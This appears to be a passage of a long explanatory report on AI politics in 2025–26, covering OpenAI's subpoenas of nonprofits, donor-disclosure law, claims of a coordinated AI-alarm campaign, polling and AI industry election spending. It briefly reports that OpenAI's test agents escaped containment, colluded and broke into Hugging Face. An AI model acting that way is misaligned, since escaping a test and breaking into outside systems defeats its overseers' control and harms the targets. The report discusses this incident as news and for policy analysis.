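Kwon gave the same reason for the other subpoenas. He wrote that after Musk sued, several groups backed Musk's opposition to the restructuring, and that some of them, such as The Midas Project, were "suddenly newly formed". Johnston answered in October 2025 that he had founded it 19 months earlier, which would be March 2024. That is within weeks of Musk's first lawsuit, so Kwon had the timing roughly right. But many people were worried about OpenAI by then, so the timing is weak evidence that the group and the lawsuit had the same funder.

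On SB 53, Kwon said that lawyers normally ask for "all" documents and then negotiate a narrower request, and that OpenAI had never opposed the bill. Calvin disputes the second claim, saying that OpenAI asked Newsom to waive the bill's requirements for any company that does evaluation work with the federal government.

Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, described a broader aim of learning whether the groups' backers "hold direct equity stakes in competitors", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. That's a fair question to ask in public, since Tallinn, for example, had ties to both FLI and Anthropic. But OpenAI had countersued Musk and xAI, not Anthropic, so a donor's Anthropic shares would have proved nothing in this case.

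Some of the strongest criticism came from Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, who wrote that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying that "this doesn't seem great." He agreed that Musk was out to get the company and thought it had every right to take part in debates about regulation. But he objected that OpenAI would lose the public's trust if it even seemed to target "the little guy." He spoke for himself, and Kwon continued to defend the subpoenas.

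### Did Musk fund any of them?

Encode, The Midas Project and the San Francisco Foundation all denied any tie to Musk. Johnston pointed out that he had criticised the way Musk ran xAI even more harshly than he had criticised OpenAI.

OpenAI was suspicious of CANI partly because its chair, Jeffrey Gardner, lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits* reports that OpenAI called him a "prop" used to hide its opponent's true identity. The elderly couple who owned the house told the San Francisco Standard that they had named the company after the street, which used to be Tesla Street.

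OpenAI had better grounds for asking FLI about Musk than it had for asking the others, because he pledged $10 million to FLI in 2015 for AI safety research and signed its 2023 letter. But the gift came eight years before he founded xAI, and in the same year he helped found OpenAI, so it can't have been a payment to attack OpenAI on xAI's behalf.

### What the law protects

American courts have long limited the power to make private groups name their supporters. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the state demanded the membership lists of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, a civil rights organisation, while trying to stop it from operating there. The association supplied most of the other records but withheld its ordinary members' names, and a state court fined it $100,000. It showed the Supreme Court that members identified in the past had lost jobs and faced threats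 and violence. The court ruled unanimously for the association, finding that forced disclosure would discourage people from joining and that Alabama didn't need the names to decide whether the group had broken its rules on out-of-state corporations.

In the second important case, *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down a California rule that required charities to give the state attorney general their full Schedule B, including donors' names. California had an important interest in preventing charity fraud, but it collected names from tens of thousands of charities and rarely used them to start an investigation. It could instead have requested names only from charities it had reason to investigate. Under *Bonta*, a government that compels disclosure must have a sufficiently important purpose and tailor its demand narrowly to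 it.

In both of these cases a state wanted the names. OpenAI is a private company, but the same protection can apply to its subpoenas because it would need a court to enforce them. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), the main precedent in California's federal courts, opponents of the state's ban on same-sex marriage sought the internal messages of the campaign that had promoted it as part of a lawsuit over the ban. The appeals court held that a group resisting disclosure first has to show that it would probably discourage people from joining the group or speaking freely. The other side must then show that the information is highly relevant to its case and unavailable elsewhere, and that it has framed the request carefully. The opponents of the ban couldn't meet that standard.

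*Perry* gives its strongest protection to a campaign's private, internal discussions of strategy. Calvin's messages to legislators might therefore have received less protection than his messages to colleagues. He could still have objected that they were irrelevant or too much work to collect, since the ordinary rules of civil cases also limit what a party can demand from outsiders.

### Where the requests went too far

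Requests 1, 4 and 8 were a reasonable way to look for any hidden support from Musk. They named him and his associates, and a group with no connection to him could have answered them quickly. Requests 2 and 3 were reasonable where they concerned Musk, but they also covered messages between Encode and FLI about OpenAI, which might have had nothing to do with him.

The demand for every funder is harder to judge. OpenAI could argue that Musk might have given through a friend or an unfamiliar company, so asking only about him would miss the money. But Musk was a party to the case, and OpenAI could have asked him and his companies for records of his payments without exposing the nonprofits' other donors. A full list of funders also would not have named him if he had given anonymously through a donor-advised fund. If OpenAI still needed the list, a court could have let OpenAI's outside lawyers see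 it while keeping it from the company.

Requests 6 and 7 clearly went too far. OpenAI already had records of its own governance, and what Encode's staff thought of that governance had no bearing on what Musk had done. Request 7 concerned SB 53, which was not an issue in the lawsuit. It would have shown OpenAI how Encode was lobbying for a bill that OpenAI wanted to change, while that was still useful to know. The request to LASST about AB 501 was more relevant to the case, because that bill concerned the restructuring.

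The breadth of the requests doesn't prove that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone. Timothy Lee, a journalist who has covered such cases for 20 years, had never heard of a company behaving this way, but he thought it plausible that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) also reports that OpenAI's foundation gave $450,000 to PICO California, a member of the same coalition against the restructuring as the San Francisco Foundation, and put no special limits on its advocacy. Whatever OpenAI's motive, the subpoenas exposed small groups to legal costs. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that both complying and fighting would be expensive, and that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees.

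### The rulings and the trial

No court is known to have ruled on whether any of the seven groups had to comply. A company's lawyers can issue a subpoena without asking a judge, but if the recipient objects in writing, the company has to ask a court to enforce it. Calvin's lawyers objected and, he says, OpenAI never replied. Kwon confirmed that the lawyers had denied having some of the documents and refused to answer other requests. He wrote that discovery had closed and that this ended the matter.

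A magistrate judge had let OpenAI seek evidence about Musk's bid but reconsidered in August 2025 after seeing how much the company was trying to obtain. Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*, reported on 29 August that the judge had blocked further inquiries about the bid, and about any part Meta and Zuckerberg had played in it, until later in the case. This weakened the justification for request 9 and for the questions about Meta. Calvin and thezvi cite the judge's criticism in Encode's favour, but the ruling didn't decide what the nonprofits had to hand over.

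The restructuring went ahead in October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware approved it with conditions. OpenAI had agreed in May that the nonprofit would keep control.

Musk lost his case on 18 May 2026. The advisory jury decided only that he had sued too late and never considered whether his claims were true, according to Metz and Rocha in *OpenAI celebrates court win against Musk, but more challenges lie ahead*. Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, wrote instead that the jury had cleared OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breaching the nonprofit's charitable trust. The judge adopted the jury's decision, and Musk said he would appeal. The verdict left open whether he had run a campaign against OpenAI through other people.

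On its website in November 2026, OpenAI still accuses Musk "and his intermediaries" of a smear campaign and says there is evidence that he coordinated with Zuckerberg. It doesn't name any of the seven nonprofits there as an intermediary.

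## Was the AI alarm of 2026 a coordinated campaign, as the Trump administration and its allies say?

OpenAI had suspected one rival of directing its critics. In September 2026 the Trump administration and its allies made the much broader claim that effective altruists were behind the summer's alarm about AI. Campaigners coordinated parts of it, mostly in the open. Two nonprofits helped employees of AI companies organise a public letter, and somebody clearly prepared the publicity for a researcher's resignation. But nobody has shown that a hidden sponsor paid for either, and the alarm began with a security breach that embarrassed OpenAI.

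### From the breach to Amodei's essay

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its experimental agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face. Two members of Congress from California responded with bills two days later. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the breach as his reason. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced an amended version of the FRONTIER Act. On 28 July some 1,300 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", the open letter asking the government to slow automated AI development. METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page investigation of the breach on 26 August.

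About two weeks later Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and wrote on X that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The Stanford Review counts 175 million views of his thread and reposts by 27 members of Congress. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed it within hours.

In less than eight weeks, the heads of four competing companies publicly adopted a demand that people had associated mainly with campaigners, so it's easy to see why opponents suspected a plan.

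### The administration's response

Trump replied by calling the fears a hoax and questioning the motives of the people raising them. In a post quoted in Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026), he wrote that the people who say AI will destroy the world and that data centres are bad for neighbourhoods are the same people who warned about climate change. He promised that the public would soon learn they were "working for people" who did not have America's best interests in mind. He is not known to have produced evidence for this since.

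The Defense Department posted its slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" in the same week. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, reported on 17 September that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. Sacks reused his phrase from the previous year, "Doomer Industrial Complex". Friendly media joined in, with the New York Post calling effective altruism a "wacky cult" and the Daily Caller calling it "The AI Doomsday Cartel".

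The following week a memo began to circulate in the White House. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that an outside political adviser to Trump wrote it. The memo claims that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and names Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the movement's network. It calls their personal ties "The Anthropic knot". It also claims that the movement puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and possible machine minds over Americans.

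Most of this has no bearing on whether anyone organised the alarm. A person's concern for shrimp doesn't show whether they are right about AI or whether they are acting with others. The memo lists unpopular ideas, including veganism and abortion, but does not directly connect them to Amodei. The list is better evidence of why the administration chose this opponent. Sources told Axios that Trump's surrogates saw Amodei as an easy target because of his politics and his focus on safety. Effective altruists also lean left, with 70% on the left in a 2024 survey that Forlini cites.

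The memo came too late to have inspired the Defense Department's post, but together they look like an ordinary political campaign. An adviser wrote talking points, officials passed them around, and a department published memes. Axios did not name the adviser, so the public cannot tell who, if anyone, paid for the work. A campaign's involvement doesn't make the claims in a memo or an open letter false.

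### The Stanford Review's evidence

The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, published the most detailed case for coordination in October 2026. It alleges a "premeditated effort" by Silicon Valley's effective altruists to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. Its evidence varies widely in strength.

| Kind of evidence | Example | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Documented support | Guidelight AI Standards and Encode gave "organizational support" to the employees' letter | Campaigners helped to organise the letter |
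| Shared funders | The SFF and FLI have funded both Encode and Redwood | The groups rely on some of the same donors |
| Past jobs and personal ties | A leader of Guidelight was a director at Longview in 2024 and 2025 | The people involved move in the same circles |
| Timing | The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his thread appeared | Somebody prepared the publicity |

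The documented support is the strongest evidence here, and also the least secret. The Stanford Review quotes a statement that names both nonprofits and describes them as independent, which suggests that the organisers disclosed their role themselves. Encode also publishes its main funders. Employees of rival companies would find it hard to collect 1,300 signatures without outside help, and trade unions, churches and business associations organise letters in the same way.

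Shared funders are weaker evidence of coordination than they look, because a few donors supply so much of the field's money. If one donor funds 70% of the groups in a field, there is a 49% chance that it funds both of two groups picked at random, even if those groups have never spoken to each other. With three groups, the chance is still 34%. The overlap does matter to a reader who treats each group as an independent source, but it can't show that the groups planned anything together.

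Past jobs are even weaker evidence of coordination. The Stanford Review links Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley and Steven Adler, to EA organisations, but both also used to work at OpenAI, which is a simpler explanation of how they knew people at AI companies. The newspaper also cites old forum accounts and who one of Redwood's founders used to date. David Sacks edited The Stanford Review as a student, which by the same method would link its investigation to the administration, but this would be very poor evidence that he was involved.

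### Facts that don't hold up

Some of the details are wrong or misleading. The Stanford Review says that Jaan Tallinn founded and leads both the SFF and FLI, which makes two of Encode's funders look like one man's operation. Tallinn finances the SFF, but he was only one of several founders of FLI, whose president is Max Tegmark.

It also notes that Longview received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, just after mentioning that Hedley worked there. But FTX collapsed in 2022, two years before Hedley became a director. It describes Adler's former employer, the Roots of Progress Institute, as the creation of a "fellow effective altruist", Jason Crawford, but Crawford is best known for a different movement, progress studies, which wants science and technology to advance faster. Adler's donation to a super PAC that Anthropic indirectly funds shows what he supports, but he gave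 that money rather than receiving it.

The claim about Congress also needs correcting. Anthropic ranks first among contributors to Obernolte's campaign committee and second among contributors to Lieu's. Federal law bars companies from giving directly to candidates, so a ranking like this normally adds up gifts from a company's employees and from any political committee it runs. The gifts may still have made both men more willing to listen to Anthropic. Two days is also very little time to write a bill, so Lieu or his allies may well have had ideas ready. Obernolte certainly did, since his bill revised an earlier text. Politicians who already want a law often wait for an event that makes it easier to pass.

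The Stanford Review also slightly exaggerates the breach. It says that more than 1,200 agents colluded to escape and gain access to outside systems. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

### Coxon's thread

The timing of Coxon's resignation is the most suspicious part of the story. His X account was less than a week old and had no followers or earlier posts, yet three accounts reposted his thread within 15 minutes. They included those of Nathan Calvin of Encode and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. People don't usually find an account with no followers that quickly, so the reposters had probably heard about it in advance, as the Wall Street Journal certainly had.

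This is good evidence that the publicity was planned, but not that anyone paid Coxon, told him what to say or persuaded him to resign. An employee who wants the public to hear a warning will naturally call a newspaper first and ask sympathetic people to share it, as companies do when they launch a product. NDTV reported that he left before his Anthropic equity vested, so he probably lost money by going. The charge would be much more serious if a campaign group had secretly promised to make up the loss or had written the thread, but the Stanford Review offers no sign of either.

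A more basic problem with its larger theory is that the sequence starts with the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's own agents carried out and no campaigner could have scheduled. Effective altruists could have been ready to exploit an accident, but that would be opportunism, not fabrication. The investigation by METR and Redwood also fits poorly into an effective altruist plan, because OpenAI had let the two groups in and, as Fortune reported, published its own account on the same day.

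The plan would also have had to include Musk and Altman, who had been fighting each other in court until May. Commercial interests can explain their agreement with Amodei without any involvement by effective altruists. Popular Information's *Corporate mercenary is a bipartisan profession* (2026) points out that Amodei acknowledged in his essay that regulation would let the leading companies coordinate without breaking antitrust law. Without regulation, competitors who agree among themselves to slow down may be breaking that law. Legislators have more reason to examine this possible benefit to the companies than a researcher's old forum account.

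The Stanford Review concedes that a slowdown could reduce existential risk. It ends by questioning the EA network's "ultimate motives" but doesn't say what they might be.

Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, accuses organisations that warn about AI of being backed by Anthropic's allies. Kevin Bass made a similar accusation against METR. The Harvard Salient's *The Effective Altruism Trojan Horse at Harvard* is about how effective altruism recruits, and says that paid "campus organizers" pretend to be undergraduates. That would be deceptive, but the job advertisement it quotes asks for people who can "build rapport" with 18-year-olds and doesn't ask them to lie about who they are.

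### What the polls can show

If campaigners had created the public's concern in the summer of 2026, earlier polls should have found much less of it. Few pollsters asked the same question before and after. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* covers three years, and the Reuters/Ipsos poll in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers about a month.

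| Question and group | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, liberals | 42% (2023) | 61% (September 2026) |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, conservatives | 45% (2023) | 44% (September 2026) |
| AI has a negative effect on society, all adults | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (20 September 2026) |

More than two in five people in both political groups were already concerned in 2023. An accuser could reply that campaigners were already active then, since FLI published its pause letter that March. Concern has since risen only among liberals. That rise might reflect the campaigns, Trump's enthusiasm for AI, better AI systems or all of these, and it could have happened at any point in the three years.

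The Reuters/Ipsos poll is better suited to detecting an effect of Coxon's thread and Amodei's essay, because it was conducted just before and just after them. It shows a rise of only three points. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, and if the August poll was about as large, chance alone could easily produce that difference. So the two most dramatic events of the campaign barely changed this measure, although 69% of respondents had followed the news of the companies' calls for a slowdown. The breach might have had a larger effect, but this comparison would miss it because the August poll came after the breach.

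Politico's poll, in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, can't settle whether the alarm was coordinated. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) breaks the figure down into 17% who thought destruction almost certain, 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. Public First, the London research firm and not the American political group, interviewed 2,064 adults between 13 and 15 September, right after Amodei's essay, when worry may have been at its highest. Forlini treats the result as a sign that anti-AI feeling grew after the administration began its attacks, but the interviews took place in the same few days as the first attacks.

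People's specific fears are more informative. In an October poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, the largest share, 73%, saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, which the companies' agents had been caught doing. In the same poll, 65% saw a high risk of many lost jobs, and only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, the smallest share. That supports Matthew Adelstein's point that the public's worries do not closely match the donors' message.

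CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in mid-September that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other ways, and that views did not closely follow party. Other polls found larger differences between the parties. In the October poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. The parties may agree that AI needs watching but disagree about how urgent that is.

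None of these polls compared people who had seen the campaigns with similar people who hadn't, so the campaigns could have added to the worry, but much of it existed before they began.

### Who was alarmed, and by what

The companies' own disclosures are the strongest evidence that the alarm had a real cause. In a mid-September letter, seven Democrats and three Republicans in the House asked their leaders to take up AI legislation at once. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*, they cited incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had reported, and noted that OpenAI took about a week to learn that its model had hacked Hugging Face. Lieu and Obernolte both signed, so a sceptic could doubt that the letter was independent of Anthropic's friends. But the central facts came from OpenAI, which had spent the previous year fighting some of the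 safety groups in court filings. The disclosure also led Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, to investigate OpenAI.

Supporters of federal action ranged from Senator Bernie Sanders to Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. Moskovitz and Tallinn are unlikely to have organised both.

The breach showed that OpenAI had failed to contain and monitor its agents. Campaigners sometimes jumped from that to the claim that AI is likely to kill everyone, which the breach did not show. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but that figure is his judgement, not a measurement.

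### Replies from effective altruists, and criticism from the left

Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP in an interview published by Khaleej Times on 9 November that effective altruism's ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes". He said it would be false to equate the movement with AI safety, because global health had received much more money for many years. He is right about the past but may not be right about 2026, since Coefficient expects to commit more to AI safety this year than it directed to all causes in some recent years.

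Sjir Hoeijmakers of Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, thought it was good that effective altruism had no leader or spokesperson, even if this sometimes left the movement's story untold. The lack of a leader counts against only the cruder versions of the coordination charge, because a small group can still coordinate within a leaderless movement.

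Nadav Brandes, a geneticist attending an EA conference in New York, said that without the movement's pioneers "nobody would still today take this issue very seriously". He meant it as praise, but it also helps the accusers, because if he's right, the money and effort did influence what people believe. However, a supporter of any successful cause would say the same.

Anthropic's leaders have mostly tried to distance themselves from effective altruism (EA). Daniela Amodei said in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Scribner notes that Time had found deep EA ties among the company's early staff and funders. Both can be true, but her denial would be more convincing if she acknowledged those ties.

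EA also has critics who don't support Trump. A Democratic donor with a stake in an AI company told Axios that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy" and dangerous. Jacobin, attacking the movement from the left on 23 November, said it pays its own members and gave the example of Manifund hiring Caroline Ellison, a former executive in Bankman-Fried's businesses with a fraud conviction. That complaint about favouritism and poor judgement fits badly with the memo in which the White House accuses the same people of caring too much about foreigners.

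### The inquiries into nonprofit money

In his post, Trump treated people who fear AI and people who oppose data centres as one group. The official inquiries of 2026 have concerned opponents of data centres and left-wing organisations that have little to do with AI. No inquiry is known to have named an AI safety group.

On 22 September two Republican House committee chairmen, Jason Smith of Ways and Means and John Moolenaar of the China committee, wrote to the Treasury and the IRS to ask whether tax-exempt groups with Chinese ties had financed opposition to data centres. According to RedState, their letter says that a network linked to Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai, moved $278 million into American advocacy groups. It also cites a report by the Bitcoin Policy Institute that links the Party for Socialism and Liberation to 21 campaigns in 14 states. Smith told NOTUS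 that such nonprofits should lose their tax exemption.

There is some evidence of Chinese activity, but on a small scale. In June OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that had produced posts blaming data centres for higher electricity prices. In August X found about 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts, but only about 200 (0.1%) were posting on the subject. OpenAI said the operation it found had exploited existing disputes.

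Smith's committee had subpoenaed three organisations linked to Singham in July: The People's Forum, BreakThrough News and Tricontinental. *House Panel Warns Singham-Linked Nonprofits Of Possible Depositions Over Subpoenas* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the committee gave them until 20 October to comply and threatened to question 21 of their officials and staff under oath. BreakThrough News objected that the committee was targeting its journalists for their views. Representative Darin LaHood complained that by the time Singham's money reached a nonprofit, shell companies and donor-advised funds had removed his name "three or four times". Some AI safety money also passes through donor-advised funds, so a law against this practice would affect safety groups too.

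Less is known about what the tax authorities are doing. Freedom Bunker's *Internal Memo Reveals What Trump’s IRS Has Been Doing To Left-Wing Groups* (2026), which draws on a New York Times report, describes at least four criminal investigations and at least four referrals of tax-exempt groups for audit between March and July. The IRS memo doesn't name the targets, but the work was part of a crackdown on Antifa and political violence, so AI safety groups are unlikely to be among them. In a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), senators objected to a separate plan, reported by the New York Post, to review the tax status of groups such as George Soros's Open Society Foundations, noting that federal law forbids senior executive branch officials to ask the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer. The same law would protect Coefficient Giving if the White House wanted to act on its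 own memo.

An inquiry that never mentions safety groups could still affect them. In July the House Ways and Means Committee argued in a statement that the ban on foreign donations to members of Congress should extend to nonprofits. Tallinn is Estonian, so a rule written with Singham in mind could block donations from one of the field's longest-standing donors.

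## What has been exposed about the AI industry's own political money?

Marc Andreessen, who suspected that people paid to warn about AI were acting out of self-interest, is one of the largest donors to Leading the Future, the political network that opposes restrictive AI rules. Reporters have shown that a marketing agency working for Build American AI, the network's nonprofit arm, offered influencers money to spread the group's message. They have also found less direct links between the network and an AI-written news site, and between the network and anonymous social media accounts on both sides of the debate.

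### The network and its donors

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and copied the method of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. As Sledge describes it, an industry raises a very large fund, spends it against candidates who want strict rules, and rewards friendly ones in both parties. Leading the Future supports Democrats through the super PAC Think Big and Republicans through another, American Mission. Build American AI is a 501(c)(4) that runs policy advertisements. According to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), the network's leaders are Josh Vlasto, who used to work for Democrats and later spoke for Fairshake, and Zac Moffatt, who specialises in digital strategy for Republicans.

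The network wants one national set of AI rules that would override state laws. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that Build American AI and its affiliates had supported efforts to overturn state laws but had never given concrete details about what the national rules should require.

Federal Election Commission records show who funds the super PACs. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their firm, Andreessen Horowitz, gave a combined $50 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million. Smaller donors include Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, and the investor Ron Conway. Transformer found that Perplex AI, an entity technically separate from the AI search company Perplexity, had given $100,000. The law bars Perplexity itself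 from such gifts because it is a government contractor.

Some of these donors have since pulled back. In September 2026 the New York Times reported that the Brockmans had backed out of a pledge to give another $25 million. NDTV Profit attributes the decision to protests by OpenAI employees after the network helped defeat Alex Bores, a New York legislator. Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said through a spokesperson in October that he would not give again.

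The withdrawn pledge is a reason to treat the network's own totals as cautiously as those quoted against safety groups. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million in 2025, but its main committee's filing for that year showed $50.3 million. Some of the difference may have gone to affiliates, and some may only have been pledged.

### Does Leading the Future speak for OpenAI?

OpenAI wrote in a June 2026 post that the Brockmans gave to Leading the Future "in a personal capacity". The company said that it does not direct the group or have visibility into its operations, and that no outside political group represents its views. It has also denied giving money to Build American AI.

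Obsolete, a newsletter hostile to the network, collects reasons to doubt that OpenAI and the network are as separate as claimed. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, took part in the first conversations about the project and "helped set up" the group, according to the Wall Street Journal and WIRED. Lehane told WIRED that he was no longer involved in its daily work or decisions. Brockman told WIRED that his political gifts served OpenAI's founding mission. In June, Build American AI's director, Nathan Leamer, texted a Transformer reporter a message that referred to OpenAI as a funder. OpenAI again denied this.

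None of this proves that OpenAI contributed. If the company had given directly to the super PACs, they would have had to name it in their filings. A gift to Build American AI could stay private, but Leamer may have been thinking of Brockman. Lehane's role in founding the group is better documented, and it means that "personal capacity" does not fully describe how OpenAI's leaders were involved.

What Congress believes about OpenAI's ties to Leading the Future may matter more than the legal position. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, wrote that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. OpenAI can deny the connection when the group embarrasses it and still benefit when a legislator assumes one. The ambiguity also hurts OpenAI, because its executives now call for federal safety rules while a group that its president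 funded supports candidates who oppose "heavy-handed" regulation. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a political group formed to counter Leading the Future, calls such support for regulation "lip service". Alternatively, Brockman and his company may have disagreed, or OpenAI's position may have changed after his gift.

### Paid influencers and a list of supporters

The influencer campaign came to light because a marketing agency tried to recruit a journalist who covers influencers. In May 2026 Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that agencies were offering people up to $5,000 for a TikTok video warning about Chinese AI. A staff member of one agency, SM4, told her the agency was running the campaign for Build American AI to shift public debate by presenting China's progress as a danger to Americans. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* notes that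 influencers don't always label political messages clearly.

This is strong evidence, because Lorenz received an offer herself and the agency explained its purpose. It doesn't show how many people accepted, or whether any of them said something they didn't believe. Even if an influencer was already worried about China, viewers would still want to know about the $5,000.

Build American AI also boasted of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer found that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on Google and Meta ads asking people for their contact details, or a little over $1 a name. The ads asked readers to help America "beat China" and keep jobs at home. A few of the ads mentioned a national standard, so some people may have signed up thinking they were supporting stricter regulation.

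The people on the list appear to be mostly real, and the group that collected their names did not hide its own name, so the list is not strictly astroturfing, but calling it "grassroots" is generous. Brad Carson, who co-leads Public First Action, called it "vaporware". It could still be useful in Washington. Stand With Crypto, a similar group created by the exchange Coinbase, let the cryptocurrency industry talk about what a "crypto voter" wanted instead of what a few executives wanted.

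### The news site without reporters

In April 2026 Nathan Calvin of Encode received an interview request from "Michael Chen" of a news site called The Wire by Acutus. He forwarded it to Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, who could find no such reporter. Johnston then read the code that the site sends to every visitor's browser and found a form for giving an AI background information, a button for generating a story and several references to an "AI interviewer" (Johnston 2026, *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*). A Harvard professor had apparently given his views to this software, believing he was helping independent journalists.

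Johnston also ran the site's 94 articles through a detector, which classed 69% of them as entirely written by AI. Detectors make mistakes, so the code and the site's records are better evidence. The records show that the operators published 42 articles that the site's automated reviewer had marked as needing revision.

He connected the site to Leading the Future through several people and firms. Only four posts on X linked to the site, and Patrick Hynes, who runs the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or shared two of them. Novus lists as a client the consulting firm Targeted Victory, whose chief executive, Moffatt, co-founded Leading the Future. Futurism's *Pressing Matter* fairly described this as "not a smoking gun". Only about 15% of the site's articles concerned AI, and many of the others favoured drug companies, property groups or Republican Senate candidates. The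 site looks more like the work of a public relations firm serving many clients than something Leading the Future built for itself.

Leading the Future replied that it had not known about the platform, that an outside vendor appeared to have used it, and that the group had ended the vendor's contract. So someone working for the network probably did use the site. No one has shown that Leading the Future ordered the articles or knew how the vendor produced them.

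Johnston is not neutral. OpenAI had subpoenaed him the year before, and he says an anonymous account linked to the same political operation had been attacking him. His involvement matters little for the code, which anyone could check, but it is a reason to be more cautious about his suggestion that "OpenAI's super PAC" was funding the site. The articles probably persuaded hardly anyone. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reports that the site had almost no traffic and published nothing more after the story broke.

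### Accounts on both sides

Obsolete reports that later in 2026 Lorenz and Johnston linked Build American AI to two anonymous X accounts. One, "Doomers are dumb", mocked people who fear AI, and the other, "John Doomer", posed as one of them. "John Doomer" posted a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911" two weeks before an attack on Sam Altman's property. People associated with the super PAC had blamed this kind of language for the attacks on Altman.

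If Build American AI paid for both accounts, this is the worst of the exposures, because a hidden sponsor would have been posing as its opponents to make them look violent, which goes beyond ordinary astroturfing. But a vendor might have run the accounts without approval, as Leading the Future says happened with the news site, so the link doesn't establish who decided on the posts. Johnston also found automated pornographic accounts promoting posts from groups in the network. This is even weaker evidence, because anyone can buy that kind of promotion, including someone who wants to embarrass the group being promoted.

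### Both sides' money in the midterms

| | Leading the Future | Public First | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named gifts | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, $50 million; the Brockmans, $25 million | Dario Amodei, $1 million | By October 2026 |
| Spending on primaries | $27.4 million | About $23 million | 2026 |
| Spending on Bores's primary | $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him | June 2026 |
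| All midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million | November 2026 |
| Federal lobbying by the donors' AI company | OpenAI, $1.76 million | Anthropic, $720,000 | 2024 |

Most of the election figures come from Federal Election Commission filings, but Public First calculated its own total. The figure for Leading the Future's primary spending comes from TechCrunch and is repeated in UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Subtracting that figure from the $50.7 million that Sledge found for both networks leaves about $23 million for Public First. The lobbying figures come from the companies' reports to Congress. Both companies spent more in 2025.

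By these totals, the safety side spent more on the midterms than its main opponent, so safety groups that say they are badly outspent can't use this election as an example. People at AI companies gave to both networks, so the table doesn't compare the industry with outsiders. Anthropic itself gave to Public First Action on the condition that none of the money pays for election work.

The two totals add up to $117 million, considerably more than the public record shows for federal races. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts spending by all AI super PACs in House and Senate races at $79 million. That figure comes from a tracker run by the writer Molly White, who relies mainly on the commission's data and takes no industry money. At least $38 million is therefore missing from her count. Some of it went to state elections, including more than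 $2 million that Leading the Future spent on advertisements for Byron Donalds, a candidate for governor of Florida. The networks' totals may also include spending on staff, polling or advertisements that did not name a candidate.

The industry is much further ahead in registered lobbying. Meta, which also develops AI models, spent about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, more than 30 times as much as Anthropic. Meta's total covered many subjects besides AI. Lobbying also continues every year, while most election spending stops in November.

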